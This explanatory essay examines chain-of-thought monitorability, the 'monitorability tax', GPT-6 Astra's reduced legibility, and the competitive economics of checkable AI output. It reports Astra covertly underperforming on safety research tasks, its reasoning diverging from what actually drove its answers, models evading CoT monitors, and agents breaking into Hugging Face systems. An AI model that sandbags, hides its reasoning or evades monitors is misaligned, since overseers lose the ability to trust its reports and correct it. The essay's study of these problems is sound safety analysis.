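Other spending is more informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment, which takes staff time and computing. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax". A developer could use this extra computing on every query without rewarding readable reasoning.

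These concerns give developers little reason to leave final answers hard to check. Legibility, as Kirchner and colleagues define it, does not depend on how the model reached its answer, so a checkable answer is useful even if the chain of thought is misleading. The remaining safety concern is that rewarding legible answers may also change the reasoning. A developer could test for this by measuring monitorability with and without the reward, or avoid it by using a translator.

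## What has GPT-6 Astra shown about the price of readable reasoning?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as its most capable model yet, writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found Astra substantially harder to monitor but released it anyway, on the grounds that it respected safety and security restrictions better than Sol did. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would have had to give up to keep Astra as easy to monitor as Sol, because there is no known public comparison between Astra and a version of it built to reason at greater length.

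### Paying for longer reasoning

The monitorability tax is the extra computing that a smaller, easier-to-monitor model uses when it reasons for longer to match a larger one. Inc. Russia, a business news site, points out that this could mean higher costs and longer waits at a company that handles millions of requests.

The computing needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens it writes. If the small model has $N_s$ parameters and writes $T_s$ tokens, and the large one has $N_l$ and writes $T_l$, then

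$$\text{tax} = \frac{N_s\,T_s}{N_l\,T_l} - 1$$

Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters answers a question after writing 1,000 tokens, and one with 100 billion needs 6,000 tokens to answer it equally well. The small model does a quarter of the work per token but writes six times as many tokens, so the tax is 50%. If the large model's answer costs 2 cents in computing, a service that answers a million questions a day would pay an extra \$10,000 a day for reasoning it can monitor more easily. Users would probably wait longer too. If the small model writes 200 tokens a second and the large one writes 80, the wait is 30 seconds instead of 12.5.

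With these invented figures, the small model would be cheaper if it needed fewer than 4,000 tokens. The size of the tax therefore depends on how much extra reasoning a smaller model needs to match a larger one, which will vary by task. On some hard tasks, no amount of extra reasoning may be enough.

*CoT Monitoring* had used the same phrase for a different loss. Light training against a monitor made agents more capable and better behaved, and they learned to hide their intentions only under heavier pressure. Because it is hard to tell when they have started hiding them, *CoT Monitoring* suggested that developers might have to avoid strong pressure on the reasoning and accept that training will achieve less. The small model, by contrast, needs extra computing for every query.

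### Reusing layers before writing a token

Astra's design may have made short reasoning more attractive. Its details are not public, but The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development, reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. The LessWrong forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the report at length.

A conventional language model passes information through its stack of layers once for each token it writes. With recurrent depth, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, information from a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so the model uses some of its layers at least twice per token. A model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory, which makes it cheaper to run.

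The looped model needs less memory because it stores fewer layers. If each layer took up 2 gigabytes, the looped model's layers would need 200 gigabytes and the 200-layer model's would need 400. The looped model would still do about as much calculation per token, since information passes through 200 layers in both.

Looping can also reduce how much reasoning a model has to write. Korbak and colleagues argued for monitoring long reasoning because a model can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps before its next token. Suppose each pass through a layer completes one step and a problem needs 600 consecutive steps. A 100-layer model can do 100 steps per token, so it must write down intermediate results at least five times before it answers. Looping through the same layers twice doubles the steps per token and reduces that minimum to two.

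Looping could reduce the total computation a model needs, even though it adds computation to each token. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens with one pass through 100 layers for each, it would run a layer 100,000 times. If a second pass per token let it solve the same problem in 400 tokens, it would run a layer 80,000 times, and it would finish sooner if each token took less than two and a half times as long. A monitor would also have 600 fewer tokens to read. Real models don't divide their work this neatly, so these figures are only illustrative.

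*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the researcher xuan, who argued that people had reacted too strongly to the news and pointed out that adding ordinary layers would have a similar effect on the reasoning. But every ordinary layer takes up memory, while a looped model reuses the layers it already has. Critics worry mainly that OpenAI or another developer will later add many more loops. Xuan thought training difficulties would probably prevent a model from making something like 100 passes per token.

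### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought. In the main tests, Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra had tried to cheat on a coding problem. OpenAI compared the monitor's answers with the known facts.

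The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

OpenAI ran the tests without any pressure on the model to avoid detection, and varied what the monitor could see:

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
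|---|---|
| The chain of thought | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs | Higher, though OpenAI puts some of the gains down to quirks of individual tests |
| Both | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The difference was especially large when both models ran at medium reasoning effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol. On several tests, Astra was about as easy to monitor as Sol when their reasoning was equally long.

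This suggests that a developer could recover some of the lost monitorability by having Astra reason for longer. To use invented figures, if Astra wrote 800 tokens where Sol wrote 2,000, matching Sol would multiply the cost of its reasoning by 2.5. OpenAI described the same trade with small and large models, but here it applies to a single model at two settings. Asking for openness in the prompt doesn't seem to work, because OpenAI found that instructions could make Astra less monitorable but not more.

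Even with longer reasoning, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol on two tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions. It gave reasons for its answers that appeared independent of what had actually influenced them. On a coding test, OpenAI also found Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous, but did not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, that Astra can solve mathematics problems this way that would take a person about 30 minutes. According to the system card, that figure may have risen roughly tenfold. The institute had little time for testing and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. OpenAI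 has no current plans to offer customers a mode without reasoning.

Understanding AI cites an independent test with a similar result. Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Fable 5.1. This figure compares odds, not completion rates, so if Fable 5.1 had completed 20% of the tasks, Astra would have completed about 68%.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra was that it behaved better. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with Sol. A model that is harder to monitor might get fewer flags for that reason alone. But OpenAI found that a monitor could catch many highly destructive actions from the actions alone, without seeing the reasoning, so missed cases may not explain the whole difference. Subtler failures are harder to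 judge this way, because deliberately poor work can look like an honest mistake.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, said the findings about evasion came largely from tests in which the company had told Astra to evade monitoring. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports a later result from ordinary work, in which OpenAI researchers noticed Astra doing poor work on safety research. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

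The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks under two descriptions. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden rubric when they called the work safety research and about 16% when they called it capabilities research. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model was being strategic. He thought it might find the safety tasks questionable without wanting to refuse them openly. The researchers usually couldn't tell from its reasoning why the safety work was worse, which is what they would have wanted a readable chain of thought to show.

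### Control over the written reasoning

OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how often a model follows an instruction about the form or content of its own reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. The test pairs questions from existing benchmarks with one such instruction each. Lower scores are better for monitoring.

Long chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared models on chains of similar length. Between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the share of chains that followed the instruction was:

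| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When OpenAI introduced the test, it tried 13 reasoning models, and no frontier model among them scored above 15.4%. Those scores cover a different range of lengths from Astra's, so the two aren't strictly comparable. More reinforcement learning had seemed to lower scores, with one small open model's falling by more than a factor of ten during training. Astra's score rose instead, and OpenAI was still investigating why when it published the system card. It was fairly confident that graders had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and more confident that architecture changes did not explain the rise.

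OpenAI found that controllability rises with the ability to work without written reasoning. One plausible explanation is that following an awkward instruction about the chain of thought could interfere with solving a problem if the model needs the text as working memory, but not if it can solve the problem without writing anything. If so, Astra's 60.9% partly measures how little it needed its chain of thought on these questions.

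The score is also weak evidence of whether a model would hide anything of its own accord, because writing in lowercase on request is very different from concealing a plan. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's later tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

### Better pretraining and fewer written steps

The November 2026 study by OpenAI, which Inc. Russia says covered models from GPT-5 to Astra, linked better pretraining to the ability to reason without text. The researchers judged pretraining by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$,

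$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives each token that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Developers want low perplexity, and lowering it is much of what they pay for when they train on more data with more computing.

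The link to unwritten reasoning makes sense because people leave out steps when they write. A textbook might say that 17 boxes of 24 eggs hold 408 eggs without showing the multiplication. To predict "408", a model has to do the calculation, or something equivalent, before it writes the number. A model that gets better at predicting such text would also get better at reasoning without writing out the steps. This explanation is only plausible, but it would account for a decline in monitorability even in a model without an unusual design.

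A developer can decide against recurrent depth and give up whatever that technique would have gained, but it is much less likely to decide against better pretraining, which improves the model at almost everything. If pretraining is a large part of the cause, developers would have to preserve monitorability some other way, perhaps by running smaller models for longer or by training models to write down steps they no longer need. The extra text would then cost money without making the answers more accurate, and that cost would probably grow as models improved.

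This ability, like controllability, is only a proxy for monitorability, since a model may still write down steps it could leave out. But the decline OpenAI expects in more intelligent models would matter a great deal to the company, which describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases.

### Did OpenAI choose capability over oversight?

Critics see Astra as a case of capability and cost winning over oversight. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had examined accidental grading at Anthropic, wrote that the reported design might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", though he had not yet read the system card. He pointed out that he and others had relied heavily on written reasoning to investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigation would have been much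 harder if nobody could have read the agents' reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned in *Red Alert* (2026) that the new technique could make such monitoring "difficult or impossible".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to The Information's report within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation in Astra and OpenAI's other current frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitorability was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons did not depend on architectural changes.

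Pachocki's figure reassured some of those who had been most alarmed. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, had called the news "very bad if true", but after the reply he described the change as only a minor increase in the number of hidden steps a model can take. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was also not too worried about twice the depth of GPT-4, though he thought a gradual move to many loops would be very bad.

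The figure rules out very long computations between tokens. It is less useful for explaining the drop from Sol to Astra, because it compares Astra with GPT-4, a model from 2023. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100, Astra's could be up to 200. OpenAI's statement would then be compatible with two cases: if Sol's depth was also 100, Astra at most doubled it, but if Sol's was only 60, the depth could have more than tripled in one generation.

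In an essay for OpenAI a few days later, Pachocki gave three causes for the decline. First, reasoning models now work in more complicated settings, where their reasoning mixes with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without writing out their reasoning.

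Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, had broadly agreed while still at OpenAI, which dismissed him and two other safety researchers around the start of October. He attributed the drop to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to its architecture, and called the trend deeply worrying. His agreement is some evidence for this explanation, since he had been pressing OpenAI to protect monitorability and had little reason to excuse the design.

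*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that something else must have contributed, because the drop was larger than earlier trends would suggest. Recurrent depth is an obvious candidate. In the system card, OpenAI's confidence that architecture was not to blame applies to controllability, and its November study found that some architectural changes help models reason without text. Shorter reasoning caused most of Astra's decline, so recurrent depth could have contributed even if OpenAI is right about controllability. The published results don't separate its effect from that of better pretraining.

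Pachocki's explanation is in some ways more worrying, because if general capability is the cause, every developer that trains a better model should expect a similar decline in monitorability. If recurrent depth were the main cause, OpenAI could remove it from the next model and see whether monitorability recovered. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that the next release was better than Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. That fits either explanation, since the next release could both share Astra's design and be more capable.

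### What is known about the motive

The Information's source said that the technique improved Astra's performance and that models using it would reveal less of their thinking. Better performance is an ordinary reason to adopt a technique. Saving memory is another, but the claim that the technique does so comes from a general account of how looped models work, and there is no public evidence of how much this mattered to OpenAI or how much money it saved.

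TNW (2026), a technology news site, noted reports that OpenAI might have deliberately limited visibility into the model to improve its capabilities, which the company had not confirmed. No public evidence shows that OpenAI wanted the reasoning to be less visible. The company probably wanted a better model and accepted less visibility as a side effect. It almost certainly knew about the risk, because OpenAI researchers had co-written the 2025 position paper, which cited research on a similar technique.

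Inc. Russia attributes the loss of transparency partly to efforts to save computing power. OpenAI names only technical causes in its summary of the November study, so saving computing power is better treated as an inference about developers' motives than as a finding of the study.

OpenAI may have paid part of the monitorability tax. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that the company used much less looping than it could have, partly to protect the chain of thought. Pachocki said that OpenAI had worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models, but he did not say that it had given up any of Astra's performance to do so. OpenAI does acknowledge a "significant compute cost" for the monitors themselves, which it now runs on all of Astra's tool-using work for customers.

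## How does competition discourage a developer from paying?

A developer that trains its models to be checkable may lose accuracy, and some of its customers, to rivals that don't. If every developer did the same, none would fall behind. Each might therefore prefer that all of them train for checkability, yet be unwilling to go first. This is a plausible reason for developers to refuse the legibility tax, but no known public document shows a frontier developer rejecting checkability training for commercial reasons.

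### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B sell similar models, and each makes a profit of 4 (in any unit) on its next release if neither trains for checkability. Each developer that trains for it adds 1 to both profits, because buyers trust AI more when mistakes are easier to catch. But if only one does, its model is slightly less accurate than its rival's, and sales worth 3 move to the rival. The developer that trains alone then makes 4 + 1 − 3 = 2, and its rival makes 4 + 1 + 3 = 8.

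| A's profit, B's profit | B trains for checkability | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A trains for checkability | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A does not | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

A makes more by skipping the training, whatever B does. If B trains, A makes 8 instead of 6, and if B doesn't, A makes 4 instead of 2. The same is true for B, so both skip it and each makes 4 instead of the 6 each would make if both trained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

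Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed games of this kind while working at OpenAI. If $p$ is the probability that B trains, A should train only if

$$6p + 2(1-p) > 8p + 4(1-p)$$

The right-hand side is always larger by 2, so A won't train no matter how much it trusts B. Askell and colleagues list four changes, besides greater trust, that make cooperation more likely: a higher payoff when both cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a rival that cooperates, and a lower payoff when neither cooperates.

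Some of these changes would not be enough to get both developers to train in this example. If a developer that trained alone made 5 instead of 2, it would train when it expected the other not to, but the other would still skip the training and make 8.

The most useful change is to reduce the 8, which is A's payoff for not training when B trains. If it fell to 5 and the other payoffs stayed the same, A would do best by copying B. If B trains, A gets 6 by training and 5 by not training. If B doesn't train, A gets 2 by training and 4 by not training. This is a coordination problem, often called a stag hunt, in which both developers training is a stable outcome, but so is neither training. A should train if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Raising the 6 above 8 would also create a coordination problem.

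Repeated releases could reduce the gain from undercutting even if the market stays the same. Suppose each developer starts by training for checkability but stops for good if its rival skips the training, and each release matters three-quarters as much to it as the one before. A developer that undercuts such a rival makes 8 once and 4 from then on, a weighted average of 5. The rival makes 2 once and then 4, an average of 3.5. A should then start training if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do the same. As Askell and colleagues point out, the threat of retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt.

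Retaliation works only if a developer notices that its rival has stopped paying the tax, and developers keep their training rewards secret. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. The checkability of a rival's answers should be easier to monitor than many other safety measures, because a developer can buy access to the rival's model and test how often reviewers catch its mistakes. But it can't run that test on a chain of thought the rival hides.

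This theory assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues accept that there may be none, since a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and from how the market reacted. They also assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. In their game, a company either cooperates fully or not at all, while a real developer could do a little checkability training and accept a small loss.

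### What a lead allows

The two developers in the game start level, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which one team may be ahead. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams.

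Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team must cut its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, so winning is worth about $s-\Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The second team therefore holds back as long as

$$s-\Delta \le s(1-e), \quad\text{or}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

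The leader can choose a safety level of $\Delta/e$, up to the maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, leads of 0.1 and 0.4 allow safety levels of 0.1 and 0.4. Halving the enmity doubles these safety levels to 0.2 and 0.8.

With checkability in place of safety and enmity at its maximum, a leader can give up exactly as much as it leads by, so a developer 5 points ahead could give up 5 points and still be level with its rival. With less enmity, the leader can give up more than its lead, because the rival would rather lose than win with a dangerous AI. This might not hold for checkability, since selling a model whose work is hard to check is much less risky for a developer than winning with a dangerous AI.

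In the model, publishing capability rankings can raise the risk of disaster, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the settings. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's is public. Risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chances are then 50% and 80% with the same settings, but developers would know something about their own models even without rankings.

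Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race, which is decisive because the first AI is so powerful. They also assume that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, and that all teams feel the same enmity towards one another. Losing matters less in the market for AI models, because a developer that comes second can still sell its model and release a better one a few months later.

### Rankings and short leads

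Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks models by combining their benchmark scores. Its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model ranks higher if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and that a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. If a benchmark grades only final answers, an unintelligible solution scores the same as a clear one. On such benchmarks, a loss of accuracy would lower a model's rank, however much easier its solutions became to check.

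Developers also emphasise accuracy when they announce models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the reasoning model o1 and reported that it solved 74% of the problems on a school mathematics competition, up from 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also published safety tests and a comparison of which model's answers people preferred, but it did not report how often people caught o1's mistakes, so customers could not compare the two models on checkability.

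The lead in capability now changes quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

Checkability training could therefore hurt a developer competitively even if it didn't reduce accuracy. Its alternating rounds take time, and a month's delay to a release would be more than half as long as the typical stay at the top. Seven weeks is the typical stay for a single model, though, and a developer can replace its own leading model with a newer one, so the figure overstates how quickly a company loses its lead.

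Developers also have to stay ahead of models that anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A closed developer that gave up 8 index points would lose most of its advantage over models that customers can run on their own machines, but a loss of 1 or 2 points would leave most of that advantage intact. (These aren't percentage points of accuracy, so the 20-point legibility tax does not translate directly into them.)

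### Price and speed

A developer could use extra computing to make its answers checkable without losing accuracy, but it would then have to charge more or earn less. A customer that runs a million tasks a month at 10 cents each pays \$100,000. If the developer passed on an extra 30%, the amount a translator added on the hard question in the earlier example, the bill would rise to \$130,000. The customer would also wait longer for each justified answer. If a rival's answers are just as accurate, a buyer who compares only accuracy, price and speed will choose the rival.

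Recovering lost accuracy can take much more computing. When OpenAI used the most common of 64 answers from o1 instead of a single answer, o1's score on the same competition rose from 74% to 83%. By Leike's measure, those nine points took 6,300% more computing. Far fewer attempts might have produced most of the gain, and current models may behave differently.

### Keeping rivals from copying

Readable reasoning can help competitors as well as customers. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding o1's raw chains of thought, along with user experience and keeping the option of monitoring them. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop.

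American developers say that rivals have since tried to copy their models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude, and using those exchanges to improve their own models. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that the three companies were extracting Claude's reasoning, among other abilities, and that OpenAI and Google had described similar attempts against their models.

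This threat gives a developer a reason to hide the chain of thought, but not to make it unreadable, since a hidden chain can still be clear to the developer's own monitors. However, hiding it removes one commercial reason to make it readable, because customers can't enjoy reasoning they don't see. DeepSeek, for example, described its work on R1's readable examples as product-driven.

Checkable answers could also make a model easier to copy, because an explanation that helps a weak judge follow each step probably helps a weak model learn those steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic has built tools to detect attempts to draw out Claude's chain of thought. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company has also added safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation. A safeguard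 that left steps out of answers would make those answers harder to check, but there is no known evidence that Anthropic's safeguards do this.

OpenAI acknowledged that hiding o1's reasoning had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them partly by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer. This training could make o1's answers more informative, but OpenAI gave no details of the method and did not report whether people found the answers easier to check.

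### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic said that competition limited how much it would do for safety on its own. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 (2026) because of what it called a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

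The old promise was conditional, though many people had understood it as unconditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought the company unlikely to pause in practice. In their view, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals didn't match them, and after the revision it starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

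An appendix to the new policy sets out these conditions. A model counts as "highly capable" if, for example, it could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
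| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic would give up some of its lead to improve safety, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the second, it would cooperate because others do, as in a stag hunt. The third could apply to checkability training if a competitor showed that the training significantly reduced catastrophic risk and Anthropic could make the same tradeoff. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy still had an appendix on competitors.

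Anthropic has paid for some safety measures alone. In its announcement of the revision, Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced its existing safeguards, mainly against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost. It doubted that it could do the same at higher levels, where the measures might be impossible without help from other developers and governments. A small legibility tax would be more like the existing safeguards than like a pause in development, which could make Anthropic lose its place at the frontier.

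The policy is direct evidence of how one developer thinks about burdens its competitors don't share, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would reject checkability training. A company also has a reason to describe a convenient change as one its competitors forced on it. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasoning but worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

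### Would a few points matter?

The prisoner's dilemma in the example depends on how many sales a developer loses to its rival when training makes its model slightly less accurate. Suppose training alone shifted sales worth 0.5 instead of 3. If the rival didn't train, a developer would make 4.5 by training and 4 by not training. If the rival did train, it would make 6 by training and 5.5 by not training. Each developer would therefore train regardless of what the other did. With the other figures unchanged, the dilemma disappears once the shift falls below 1. No known public evidence shows how large the shift would be in the real market.

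The competitive disadvantage is probably small for some uses. When people compared anonymous answers from o1-preview, an early version of o1, with those from GPT-4o, they preferred o1-preview by a large margin on mathematics, coding and data analysis. They did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks, although it was much better at hard reasoning problems. A customer who mainly wants emails drafted might not notice if a model scored a few points lower on such problems. DeepSeek evidently considered a slight loss in performance acceptable for R1, since it kept its language reward after seeing scores fall in a smaller model. Losing the top place in Epoch's index has also not stopped developers from selling models.

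The loss would matter more to customers who buy a model for its hardest tasks. A drop in accuracy from 97% to 94% on those tasks doubles the number of errors. A 20-point loss like the one Kirchner and colleagues measured would be hard to hide from them.

A developer with a clear lead could give up more for checkability training, but leads are so short that it may not expect to keep one for long. Having a lead also doesn't give the developer a reason to choose this training, and it could instead use the lead for something else, such as a lower price or an earlier release.

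Developers may also be wrong about the size of the legibility tax. Askell and colleagues point out that a collective action problem sometimes exists only because companies are mistaken about their payoffs, and that correcting those mistakes can solve it. If a developer assumes that checkability training would lower its reasoning models' scores by 20 points when the real figure is 1, it may refuse to adopt the training alone even though it would profit from doing so. A published measurement on a current model could change its decision without any agreement between rivals.

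## Will customers pay for work that is easier to check?

Customers have good reason to pay for work that is easy to check if people review most of what a model produces and missed mistakes are expensive. Studies of software teams suggest that review has become a bottleneck since AI began writing much of the code. But one company that ran into this bottleneck let people review a smaller share of the code, and making code easier to check has no benefit if nobody reviews it.

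### What a reviewed answer is worth

Customers who review a model's work can use only what their reviewers accept. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the model gets right, $a$ the share of its correct answers that reviewers accept, and $w$ the share of its wrong answers that they accept. If an accepted correct answer brings a benefit $b$, an accepted error causes a loss $L$, and each review costs $r$, the average value per task is

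$$V = p\,a\,b - (1-p)\,w\,L - r$$

Suppose model A is 80% accurate, and reviewers accept 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Model B has had checkability training and is only 60% accurate, but reviewers accept 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The accuracies are roughly those in OpenAI's experiment, while the acceptance rates are invented. With a benefit of 1 and equal review costs,

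$$V_A = 0.64 - 0.08L - r \qquad V_B = 0.54 - 0.04L - r$$

B is worth more only if the loss from an accepted error is over 2.5 times the benefit of a correct answer. A mistake in a draft slogan probably does less harm than that, but a mistake in payment software could do far more. If B's answers were also quicker to review, saving 0.05 per task, the threshold would fall to 1.25.

The result changes if B loses less accuracy. If B were 77% accurate, its value would be $0.693 - 0.023L - r$. It would provide more usable work than A and let through fewer errors, so it would be the better choice whatever an error cost. About 71% accuracy would be enough for this.

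These figures all assume that somebody reviews every answer. If the customer used every answer unreviewed, A would be worth $0.8 - 0.2L$ and B $0.6 - 0.4L$, so A would always be worth more. If the customer instead reviews a random share of the answers and uses the rest unchecked, the result depends on the accuracy gap. With the 20-point gap, B can't be worth more than A at any loss unless the customer reviews more than five-sixths of the answers. With the 3-point gap, B is worth more at any loss if the customer reviews as few as 37%.

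### When reviewers are the bottleneck

The case for B is stronger if a model can supply more work than people have time to read. Suppose reviewing one of A's answers takes 10 minutes and one of B's takes 6, and an accepted error costs as much as a correct answer brings in. In an hour, a reviewer can check six of A's answers, worth 3.4 in total, or ten of B's, worth 5.0. A customer short of reviewers should prefer B, the 60% model, even though its answers are worth less on average.

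Many software teams now seem to be short of reviewers. Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before someone merges it into the main code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for wider trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

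The company reached its goal after ten months. Adopting and using AI explained an increase of about 46% per developer, on the researchers' preferred estimate. Review changed as follows:

| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of developers reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
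| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Since the total roughly tripled, these shares imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The company's chosen measure, merged pull requests, did not show this. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same developer's other pull requests in the same month.

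He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. For example, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, though this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet. The before-and-after comparison covers only developers' output, and the figures on review just describe what happened at one company. That company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit what developers could spend on it, so the pressure on reviewers may be milder elsewhere.

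A much larger study is consistent with a bottleneck but did not observe reviewers directly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Adopting all generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

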